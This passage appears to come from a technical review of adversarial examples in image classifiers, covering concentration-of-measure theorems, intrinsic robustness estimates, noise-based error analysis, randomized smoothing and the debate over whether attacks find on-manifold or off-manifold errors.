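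Some theorems apply even to a perfect classifier because of how they define an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions. Under the first, the classifier's label for the altered input is wrong for what the input now shows. Under the second, the label differs from the one the classifier gave the original, and under the third, it differs from the original's true class. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter the true class. Larger changes can alter the true class, and a perfect classifier that correctly relabels the image then counts as fooled under the second and third definitions.

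Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) use the second definition in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They assume that a function, the generator, turns a list of d normally distributed random numbers into an image. They also assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving the list by a distance t moves the image by at most L × t for some constant L.

Any classifier divides the lists into regions according to the label of the resulting image. If no label covers more than half the probability, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 83% of lists lie within a distance of 2 of a region with another label. Each of the corresponding images is therefore within a distance of 2L of an image with another label. If images are scaled to a typical size of about √d and L is 1, that distance is about 20% of an image's size when d is 100 and about 2% when d is 10,000.

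The change needed gets smaller as the number of classes grows. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if two classifiers are accurate, many of these small changes must fool both, which helps explain why an attack built for one network often works on another.

They then estimated the limit for two real collections, using generators with d = 100. For any classifier, at least a quarter of SVHN images would get a different label after some change no larger than 36% of the image's size. For CIFAR-10, the figure was 10%. Much smaller changes altered the labels given by real networks. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, changes of 0.83% were enough to alter the labels of a quarter of images, even when the altered images had to come from the generator. On these estimates, most of that network's weakness came from something other than the geometry in the theorem.

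The theorem also applies to people, if we treat a person as a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust to small changes in an image, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large d.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generator. They consider images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and assume that no point is more than U times as likely under a given class as it would be if all pixel arrays were equally likely. They also assume that the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate the result, the chance that a random image of the class is already misclassified, or becomes so within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

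1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If U is 1, an ℓ2 change of 1 is enough to reach an error from 99.3% of images, although opposite corners of the cube are 28 apart for MNIST-sized images. But if a class used only half of each pixel's range, U would be at least 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes smaller than about 13. Even turning 500 background pixels of a digit mid-grey is a change of only 11.2.

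Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about where images come from by counting every possible pixel array equally. They show that for n by n images and any label that covers no more than half of all arrays, the fraction of arrays with that label that keep it under every change of up to cn + 2 pixels is less than 2e^(−2c²). For 224 by 224 images, changing 367 of the 50,176 pixels is enough to alter the label of 99% of these arrays.

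No limit that applies to every classifier could be much stricter, because a classifier that only checks whether an image's total brightness is above or below the midpoint can withstand a number of pixel changes that also grows in proportion to n.

Dai and Gifford apply their theorem to a person who labels images and leaves static unlabelled. If more than half of all possible images look like static, most of the images the person labels are a small change away from ones the person would leave unlabelled. They connect this with line drawings, in which a few changed pixels carry all the meaning. A classifier that agrees with people should therefore give a different answer after some small changes.

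However, "most" here means most of the pixel arrays with a given label. Natural photographs are such a tiny fraction of these arrays that every photograph could be an exception.

| Theorem | Where inputs come from | What lies near most inputs | Covers perfect classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly spread over a sphere | An error | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | An error | No |
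| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator fed with bell-curve noise | A change of label | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes with limited density on a sphere or in a cube | A label other than the original class | Yes |
| Dai and Gifford | All pixel arrays, counted equally | A change of label | Yes |

Later work extends these arguments. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues study attacks that aim for one particular wrong label. If the classifier gives that label to a large enough part of the space, the extra change needed to get it, rather than any wrong label, becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that several kinds of image network with random weights have adversarial examples.

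### How a class can escape the bounds

These theorems, except Dai and Gifford's, require the data to be spread out in some way. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure usually describes spaces where probability is spread widely. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer word "localized".

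Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart. Being localized isn't enough by itself, since two classes could occupy the same small region.

In their example on a sphere, one class lies entirely within 0.1 of a point P, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. In high dimensions, nearly all of the second class is near the equator, far from P, so a flat cut between P and the equator separates the classes with a wide margin. Shafahi and colleagues' bound doesn't rule this out, because the first class becomes so dense near P that no finite U applies. Whether natural images are localized and separated in this way is an empirical question. Xiong and colleagues list several papers that try to answer it from real datasets.

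Shafahi and colleagues also show that having many dimensions does not by itself make a task vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions but also doubles every ℓ2 distance between digits. They prove that the change needed to fool the best possible classifier doubles too, so the task is exactly as hard as before.

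Networks with ordinary training were nevertheless much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. After adversarial training, the change needed to fool the networks roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts.

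## Do real image collections have the geometry that the theorems assume?

In the sphere theorem, errors are close to almost every point because a sphere is equally wide in every direction. To see whether a similar limit could hold for handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues searched MNIST for a counterexample, namely a set that contains 1% of the images but is far from most of the others.

They searched among half-spaces. A half-space is all the points x on one side of a flat cut through pixel space, written w·x > b, where w gives the direction of the cut and b its position. They used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the data vary most, and placed the cut so that 1% of the training digits lay beyond it. The half-space also held 1% of the test digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a test digit to it was 6.59.

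The errors of real networks were closer. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance to the nearest error of about 1.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.4% and an average distance of about 5.0, although the true distance is probably smaller because attacks can miss the nearest error. The less accurate network was therefore more robust, whereas on the spheres robustness was closely tied to accuracy.

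### Why stretched data escape the bound

If data follow a bell curve, a half-space that holds 1% of them starts 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. The actual distance depends on how widely the data spread in the direction perpendicular to the half-space's boundary.

In 784 dimensions with a total variance of 1, if the variance is the same in every direction, the standard deviation in each is 1/√784, or 0.036, and the half-space starts only 0.08 from the centre. If a single direction has a tenth of the total variance (a share chosen for illustration), its standard deviation is 0.32, and a half-space perpendicular to it with the same error rate starts 0.74 from the centre, about nine times farther away.

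Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved a general version. For bell-curve data and an error set of probability μ, the share of points within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/s),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and s is the standard deviation in the widest direction. A half-space cut across that direction achieves this minimum exactly. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. It matters on a sphere only because s shrinks as dimensions are added. In MNIST, the first 100 principal directions account for most of the variance, so s stays large.

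When image data vary much more in some directions than in others, a classifier's errors can be far from most images, but they may still lie in the directions where the data vary little. Gilmer and colleagues also divided the space of MNIST images with a hyperplane perpendicular to a direction of low variance. The half-space on one side contained only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to that half-space was 0.084.

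### Estimating the ceiling from samples

The ε-expansion of a set is the set together with every point within ε of it. If the set consists of a classifier's errors, its ε-expansion contains every image that an attacker with budget ε can turn into an error. Let h be the smallest share of images that the ε-expansion of a set can hold when the set itself holds at least a share α. No classifier with an error rate of α or more can have a robust accuracy above 1 − h. Researchers call this ceiling the intrinsic robustness. An altered image counts as an error here only if the classifier's label is wrong for what the image now shows.

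Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate h for a real collection. Because nobody knows the true distribution of images, they estimated the probability of a set by the share of sampled images that fall in it. They searched only a restricted family of sets, since nobody can search them all.

A simple family of sets may leave out the best set, while a complicated one can fit chance features of the sample. When the researchers tried sets defined by neural networks, the results on training and test images differed widely. They proved that with simpler shapes the estimate converges to the true value if the number of shapes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates.

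For ℓ∞ distance, the error set was everything outside a group of boxes. The search went as follows:

1. Rank the training images by how close their neighbours are, and keep the most crowded ones.
2. Sort these into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error set, and adjust how many images to keep until the set holds about α of the data with as little growth as possible.

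On CIFAR-10, the best set of this kind contained 5.9% of test images, and its expansion at 8/255 contained 18.1%, so in principle a classifier with a 5.9% error rate could have a robust accuracy of nearly 82%. When the researchers raised α to match the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' network, the expansion contained 29% of images, while attacks on the network succeeded on 53%. The gap was much smaller on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the expansion contained 8.3% and attacks succeeded on 10.7%. The researchers concluded that the MNIST network's robustness was near its limit.

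That conclusion depended on how good the search was. Apart from sampling error, any set the search finds gives a lower bound on the ceiling, and a better search can only raise that bound.

### Half-spaces raise the ceiling

Prescott and colleagues searched half-spaces instead of boxes, for any ℓp distance with p of at least 2. Half-spaces are convenient because expanding one by ε gives another half-space with the cut moved. In ℓ∞ distance, the cut moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights in w. A good direction is therefore one where this sum is small and the data vary a lot. The program tried each principal direction, raised its weights to various powers, and kept the best result.

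They first tested the method on artificial bell-curve data, where the smallest possible expansion was known to hold 84.13% of the data. The method found one that held 84.18%. The best expansion the box method found covered all of the data.

The table shows the share of test images in each error set before and after expansion. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small grayscale images of clothing.

| Collection | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
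|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.2% → 3.6% | 1.2% → 1.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.1% → 17.5% | 5.2% → 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.8% → 10.2% | 5.2% → 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.7% → 8.1% | 5.1% → 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the upper limit on accuracy under attack is therefore at least 93.7%, compared with the 94.8% that a classifier with a 5.2% error rate achieves without an attacker. For MNIST at 0.3, the limit is above 98%, so Mądry and colleagues' network was not close to it after all.

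A hypothetical classifier that is wrong only on the brightest 5% of photographs shows how such a high ceiling is possible. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can raise a photograph's average brightness by at most about 3% of the full range, so only photographs that were already almost in the brightest 5% are at risk.

Results for ℓ2 distance are similar. Mahloujifar and colleagues used groups of balls as error sets and found one on CIFAR-10 that grew from 5.14% to 5.83% of images when expanded by a distance of 0.49. On MNIST, a set of balls grew from 1.08% to 2.12% when expanded by 1.5, while attacks of that size succeeded on 20% of images against the best defence they cite. They also tested a half-space of the kind that Gilmer and colleagues used. The average distance to it was large, but 23% of test digits were within 4.74 of it.

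### Would any real classifier make these errors?

A ceiling means that a robust error set exists. Prescott and colleagues turn this set into a classifier by assigning the true label outside it and a wrong label inside it. This requires already knowing the true labels, and they leave open whether any training method could produce such a classifier. Mahloujifar and colleagues also warn that finding one might be infeasible.

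*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) takes the objection further. The estimates use only the images, so shuffling all the labels would leave the ceiling unchanged but make the task impossible to learn.

Their example has two classes, each a round bell-curve cluster, with the true boundary halfway between them. The error set that grows least is a half-space at the far end of one cluster, away from the other class. But those points are the easiest to classify, and a trained classifier would be more likely to make mistakes near the boundary.

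Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to error sets that contain ambiguous images. They used CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define an image's label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 90% of people call a picture a cat, 10% call it a dog, and the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 0.2. An uncertainty of 1 means that another label is as popular as the official one, and 2 means that everyone chose the same unofficial label.

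More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, and the average was also below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans required the error set to have an average score of at least 0.17 and then searched groups of boxes or balls for the one that grew least.

For classifiers with an error rate of at least 8%, this correction lowered the estimated upper limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%, so the correction accounts for about a third of the gap between that network and the original limit. A network from 2024 reached 73.7%.

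A better search could also raise the corrected figure, as using half-spaces raised the earlier estimates. The threshold of 0.17 comes from the mistakes of existing networks, so the ceiling applies to classifiers that make similarly ambiguous mistakes. The ceiling also assumes an error rate of at least 8%, and a more accurate classifier could have a higher one.

Ambiguous images explain little of the remaining weakness. When Zhang and Evans made one robust network abstain on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Removing 2% of the images could have raised it to at most 60.7%, so the network must have misclassified nearly all the removed images under attack.

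*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives another label-based limit, this time on the accuracy that a mathematical proof can guarantee under attack. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which can't be zero when some inputs have no single correct label. In CIFAR-10H, people disagreed about how to label more than a third of the images.

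### Data confined to small regions

Pal and colleagues asked what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist, which comes closer to explaining how to build one than either kind of ceiling does. They proved that at least one class must then occupy a tiny volume, because high-dimensional shapes lose volume quickly when they shrink. Suppose a classifier labels every point in some region "cat". The points that keep this label under every change of size ε are those at least ε inside the region's edge. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and ε is 0.01, these points fill 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 parts in 10¹⁴, of its volume. Nearly all cat pictures must lie in that fraction of the region for the classifier to be robust on them.

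Pal and colleagues point out that small changes to images rarely affect how people classify them, which suggests that natural images do occupy small regions. Their general result shows that a robust classifier exists when such regions are far enough apart, but it gives no method for finding one.

They did find a method for a special case in which each class lies close to a flat, low-dimensional surface. The classifier describes a new image as a combination of a few training images plus a small remainder, then takes a majority vote of those training images' labels. The method comes with a proof that the predicted label stays the same throughout a flat-sided region around the image. This region can extend far in some directions, so the guarantee covers some changes that are large in ℓ2 distance.

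On MNIST, the group compared this classifier with randomized smoothing, a standard defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. They scaled every digit to an ℓ2 length of 1 and attacked the smoothed network with changes that their own method is guaranteed to withstand. At a distance of about 0.4, the smoothed network's accuracy was worse than guessing, while their classifier could still recover the true class. Such guarantees can therefore cover changes that defeat smoothing, but the choice of attacks favours the new method. Real images may also not lie near flat surfaces.

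A follow-up, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024), extends the theory to attackers who change only a few pixels. Its defence gives better guarantees than earlier ones in several settings. But it is harder to train on collections more complicated than MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even though the theory applies equally to them.

### Larger images

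In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of pixel space real classes occupy as resolution increases. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by the program that made them. They shrank each picture to several sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but kept the content the same. They then calculated the volume of a box around each class, with sides along the class's principal directions.

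At 32 by 32 pixels, an average class of seeds took up e^(−0.80n) of the volume of the cube that contains all possible images, where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 3,072, this is about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. At 96 by 96 pixels, the exponent was −2.91n. These figures are rough, because the seed collection has only 300 images per class and the researchers had to add flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies to get a volume above zero.

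Volumes this small make Shafahi and colleagues' bound useless for these images. With the 32 by 32 seeds, it would guarantee adversarial examples only if a typical pixel could change by about half the full brightness range. Successful attacks in the study needed to change a typical pixel by 1% or less.

However, small volume doesn't rule out concentration of measure. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, images from diffusion models, a common type of image generator, have an approximate form of concentration. The two findings are compatible because a bell curve that is wide in a few directions and extremely thin in the rest has a tiny volume but still satisfies an isoperimetric inequality. In Prescott and colleagues' formula, the danger depends on how ε compares with the width in the widest direction.

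Attacks needed smaller changes per pixel at higher resolution, even though the bound no longer applied. At each image size, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took the most robust of 16 networks and measured the average squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, this average fell about sixfold for the food images and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated pictures.

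The total ℓ2 distance didn't fall, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. For food images, it rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. But enlarging an image by repeating its pixels would multiply every ℓ2 distance by 6.25, so the networks lost robustness relative to the size of the images. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks. They also didn't measure how far apart the classes are, which would help show whether a robust classifier for these images exists.

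## What do errors on heavily noised images say about the nearest error?

The distribution of natural images is unknown, so Ford and colleagues studied noisy copies of a single image, whose distribution they could choose. They added independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel value and counted how often a classifier misclassified the copies. This error rate let them estimate the distance from the original image to the nearest error, even though the noisy copies are much farther away.

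### How far noise moves an image

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each of an image's n values. The squared ℓ2 distance from the image to a noisy copy is the sum of the n squared noise values. Each squared value averages σ², so the sum averages nσ² and the distance is about σ√n.

In high dimensions, nearly all noisy copies lie almost exactly this far from the original, forming a thin shell around it, because unusually large and small noise values balance out in the sum. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves it by about 5.54, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

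### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose the noise never changes the true class and the classifier is linear, so that its boundary near the image is flat. The error set is then the half-space beyond the boundary, which lies at a distance d from the image.

Only movement straight towards the boundary matters. In any single direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy is an error if it has moved more than d towards the boundary. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Solving for d gives

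d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

(For error rates below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so d is positive.)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is therefore 0.23 from the original image. The noisy copies are about 24 times as far away.

The formula for d doesn't contain the number of dimensions, n, but the size of the noise grows with √n. In three dimensions, the same noise would move a point by only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its worst-case robustness by a factor proportional to √n. In *The Robustness Problem*, Gilmer gives an ImageNet example in which a 1% error rate on random changes of size 79 implies an error at a distance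 of about 0.5.

This may help explain why Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found larger images easier to attack. If networks had the same error rate at a given σ at every resolution, d would stay constant, and the average squared change per pixel value would fall as 1/n. Testing this explanation would require measuring error rates on noisy images at each resolution.

### Why distant errors matter even for small changes

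The formula also gives the error rate that a linear classifier would need for a chosen level of robustness. Ford and colleagues considered an ImageNet classifier whose nearest error is 5 away, a distance at which people can hardly see any change. With σ = 0.6, the boundary would be 8.3 standard deviations from the image, and they conclude that errors in this noise must be rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵. (The formula gives about 4 in 10¹⁷.)

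Noise with σ = 0.6 moves a 224 by 224 colour image by about 233, while two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. To resist nearly invisible changes, a linear classifier would therefore have to make almost no mistakes on noisy copies that are farther from the original than an unrelated photograph is.

Real networks fell far short of this standard. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images with noise of up to σ = 0.6, and it mislabelled 40.3% of test images at that noise level and 26.7% without noise. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

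An attacker who only has to preserve an image's content can use distant errors directly. Distant errors also matter when the attacker must keep changes small, because a boundary that cuts off even a tiny part of the distant shell passes close to the original image.

Ford and colleagues illustrate a connection between these reasons with a flat slice through pixel space. The slice contains a test image, an altered version that looks similar, and a second test image, which is closer to the first than the altered version is. The network wrongly calls both the second image and the altered version elephants, and the two errors lie in one connected region. The researchers suggest that a defence against content-preserving changes must remove errors about as far from an image as unrelated images are from each other. A single slice can't establish this in general, but it fits the geometric argument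 that Gilmer's group made in 2018.

### What the theorem proves

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the linear formula may not apply to them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to error sets of any shape. For noisy copies of an image, it gives the same bound that Prescott and colleagues proved for Gaussian data, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If a fraction μ of the copies are errors, at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound requires no assumption about natural images.

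However, the theorem measures distances from the noisy copies, not from the original image. A CIFAR-10 classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside this ball. A typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23, but the original would be 5.71 from the nearest error.

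No theorem rules out such a classifier. Whether errors on noised images indicate errors close to the original image depends on the shape of real networks' decision boundaries.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally, one trained with noise and one trained adversarially. They also tested ImageNet networks, some trained normally and others with noise. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error.

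Most results were close to the line that the linear formula predicts. The search only covered distances up to 1 and could have missed closer errors, but the agreement suggests that adversarial examples are about as close as we would expect from the networks' errors on noisy images.

The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts. Noise training mainly increased how much noise the network could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error. When the researchers started from noisy copies of the images instead, all five networks were close to the theoretical limit, and adversarial training helped mostly by reducing the number of errors in noise.

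The formula is less reliable for individual images. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network mislabelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network was a clear exception. It resisted small ℓ∞ changes much better than an ordinary network but was less accurate on noisy images. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

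This happened because the network had learned to apply a threshold, treating dark pixels as black and bright ones as white. A threshold removes every change too small to cross it, but Gaussian noise includes some large changes. If the threshold were 0.5, for example, noise with σ = 0.3 would push about 5% of black pixels over it.

Ford and colleagues also tested several ImageNet defences that had appeared to work because they disrupted the gradients attackers use, without removing the errors. None improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. Testing in noise is therefore an easy way to spot some false claims of robustness, since it requires no attack. However, a defence can fail this test and still resist small changes, as the MNIST network shows.

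### Fog, contrast and other corruptions

If adversarial examples and errors on noisy images have a common cause, adversarial training might also help with other common image corruptions. The same study tested this on a benchmark of 15 corruptions, such as blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 for some of these corruptions. Training with noise used σ up to 0.1.

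| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Whole benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Both methods raised the overall average but did badly on fog and contrast. At the most severe level of contrast reduction, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. (These two figures are sometimes quoted for fog, where the fall was from 76.6% to 44.2%.)

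Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, attribute the difference to the scale of the patterns each corruption affects. Random noise consists largely of fine detail (high frequencies), while fog and contrast changes mostly affect broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies). Adversarial training and noise training make a network rely less on fine detail, so it depends more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

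To test this, they added wave patterns of one frequency at a time. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks were much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones.

Frequency is only part of the explanation, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy on the most severe real fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network with ordinary training. Training with AutoAugment, a varied set of image alterations, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

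### Should researchers study the nearest error at all?

In his talk, Gilmer defines an adversarial example as "the nearest error" and questions why researchers try to defend against it. Any classifier that makes errors has a nearest one, so he sees the real problem as distribution shift, where images differ from the model's training data. He hypothesizes that models fail because they rely on accidental clues. For example, if every orange in the training photographs has more orange pixels than red, a model can learn to count pixels.

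Dan Hendrycks and Gilmer made a similar case in a 2019 comment on work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that networks use patterns that predict the class but are invisible to people. Yin's group had also found such patterns. Their ImageNet network, trained only on fine detail nearly invisible to people, still reached more than 50% accuracy.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that robustness should cover far more than small ℓp changes. But they pointed out that researchers had mostly seen errors in noise as a flaw that better models wouldn't have. In their own experiments, networks trained on attacked images with the attacker's chosen labels could classify ordinary test images, so the attacks must have altered patterns that help predict the class. On this view, removing flaws such as overfitting won't be enough to make a network robust,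 because a network can be accurate on ordinary images by using fragile patterns.

The two positions are compatible. Ford and colleagues' formula relates the nearest error to errors in noise but doesn't explain why either occurs, and reliance on fragile patterns could cause both. Engstrom and colleagues also say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to such patterns.

### Later tests of the link

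In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that random noise hardly ever reveals nearby errors. They successfully attacked 94.2% of ImageNet images on a standard network. They then tried 2,000 random changes to each of these images, up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack. The network misclassified only 2.5% of the images even once.

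The results differ because the noise differed in size. Under the linear formula, noise must be about 167 times as large as the smallest successful attack to cause errors 1% of the time on a 224 by 224 colour image. Noise ten times as large as that attack should almost never cause an error. Random testing is therefore informative only if the noise is very large.

On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, noise up to ten times the size of the attack caused errors on 40.6% of the attackable test images. A linear classifier would be expected to make errors on about 0.003%. Part of the gap may exist because the attack missed closer errors, which would make the noise seem smaller relative to the nearest error than it was.

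Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined the shape of the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they found the closest point on the boundary, then the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. A single flat boundary can't have this shape, because every direction at right angles to the first would run parallel to it and never reach it.

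The formula can still give roughly the right distance. Suppose that 50 flat boundaries, all at right angles to each other and equally far from the image, together produce an error rate of 1%. Each then accounts for about 0.02%, which puts it 3.5σ from the image instead of the 2.3σ that the formula gives. At σ = 0.1, the nearest error would be 0.35 away instead of 0.23.

Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter. Many flat boundaries would put errors farther away than the formula predicts. This could explain why Ford and colleagues observed errors farther away than predicted for their adversarially trained network, but it would need a direct test.

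*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, supports the link mainly in one direction. It compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven image collections. Adversarial training usually improved accuracy under both random and worst-case changes. Methods designed for random changes kept higher accuracy on ordinary images but gave less protection against worst-case changes. Its random changes stay within a small distance of the image, so the benchmark doesn't retest the formula for heavy noise.

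Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, added noise to CIFAR-10 images both in training and when the network was in use. Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack rose from 1.3% to 49.6%. But accuracy was only 12.0% under EoT, an attack that accounts for the randomness by averaging over many noise samples, so some of the apparent protection came from making the attacker's search harder.

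### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it, and does not assume that the network is roughly linear. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the result of the vote.

Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies get the label "cat". If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, this share can fall at most to

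Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the worst case, the boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. "Cat" then keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). If the other copies are all errors, then μ = 1 − p, and this distance equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same as in the linear formula. It is the distance to the nearest error for a linear classifier, and a distance within which no change can alter the vote for a smoothed classifier of any shape.

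The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network, which may still have errors very close to the image. The guarantee also depends on how the network labels distant images. A guaranteed distance of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 requires the network to give the winning label to at least 97.7% of noisy copies, and for a 224 by 224 colour image those copies are at a distance of about 97 from the original.

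Testers can only estimate p from a sample. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, testers can guarantee a distance of only about 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence. Guaranteeing a much larger distance therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was provably correct on 49% of test images for every ℓ2 change smaller than 0.5.

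Later methods use a diffusion model to remove much of the noise before the network labels each copy. The cleaned images differ somewhat from ordinary ones, which can cause new mistakes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this by training the classifier on the denoised images that are hardest to classify. At a distance of 1.25, this raised the share of MNIST digits with a guarantee from 89.8% to 92.0%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the denoising to each image, which improved both guaranteed and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

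## Do adversarial examples lie on the data manifold or off it?

Gaussian noise moves an image in a random direction. If natural images lie on a k-dimensional manifold in an n-dimensional pixel space, only about √(k/n) of the length of a random step runs along the manifold. With k = 20 and n = 3,072, that is 8%. The errors found by adding noise are therefore mostly off the manifold. An attacker chooses the direction, so an adversarial example could lie on the manifold or off it.

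- Under the off-manifold hypothesis, the classifier is right almost everywhere on the manifold but wrong at many points just beside it. A defender could then try to recognize attacked images as unnatural, or move them back to the manifold before classifying them. Better accuracy on ordinary images would not help much.
- Under the on-manifold hypothesis, a typical image has an error close by on the manifold itself. The attacked image is then as natural as any other, so there is nothing to detect or undo. The remedy is to make fewer ordinary mistakes.

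A classifier can have both kinds of error, so the dispute is mainly about which kind attacks usually find.

### The tube around the manifold

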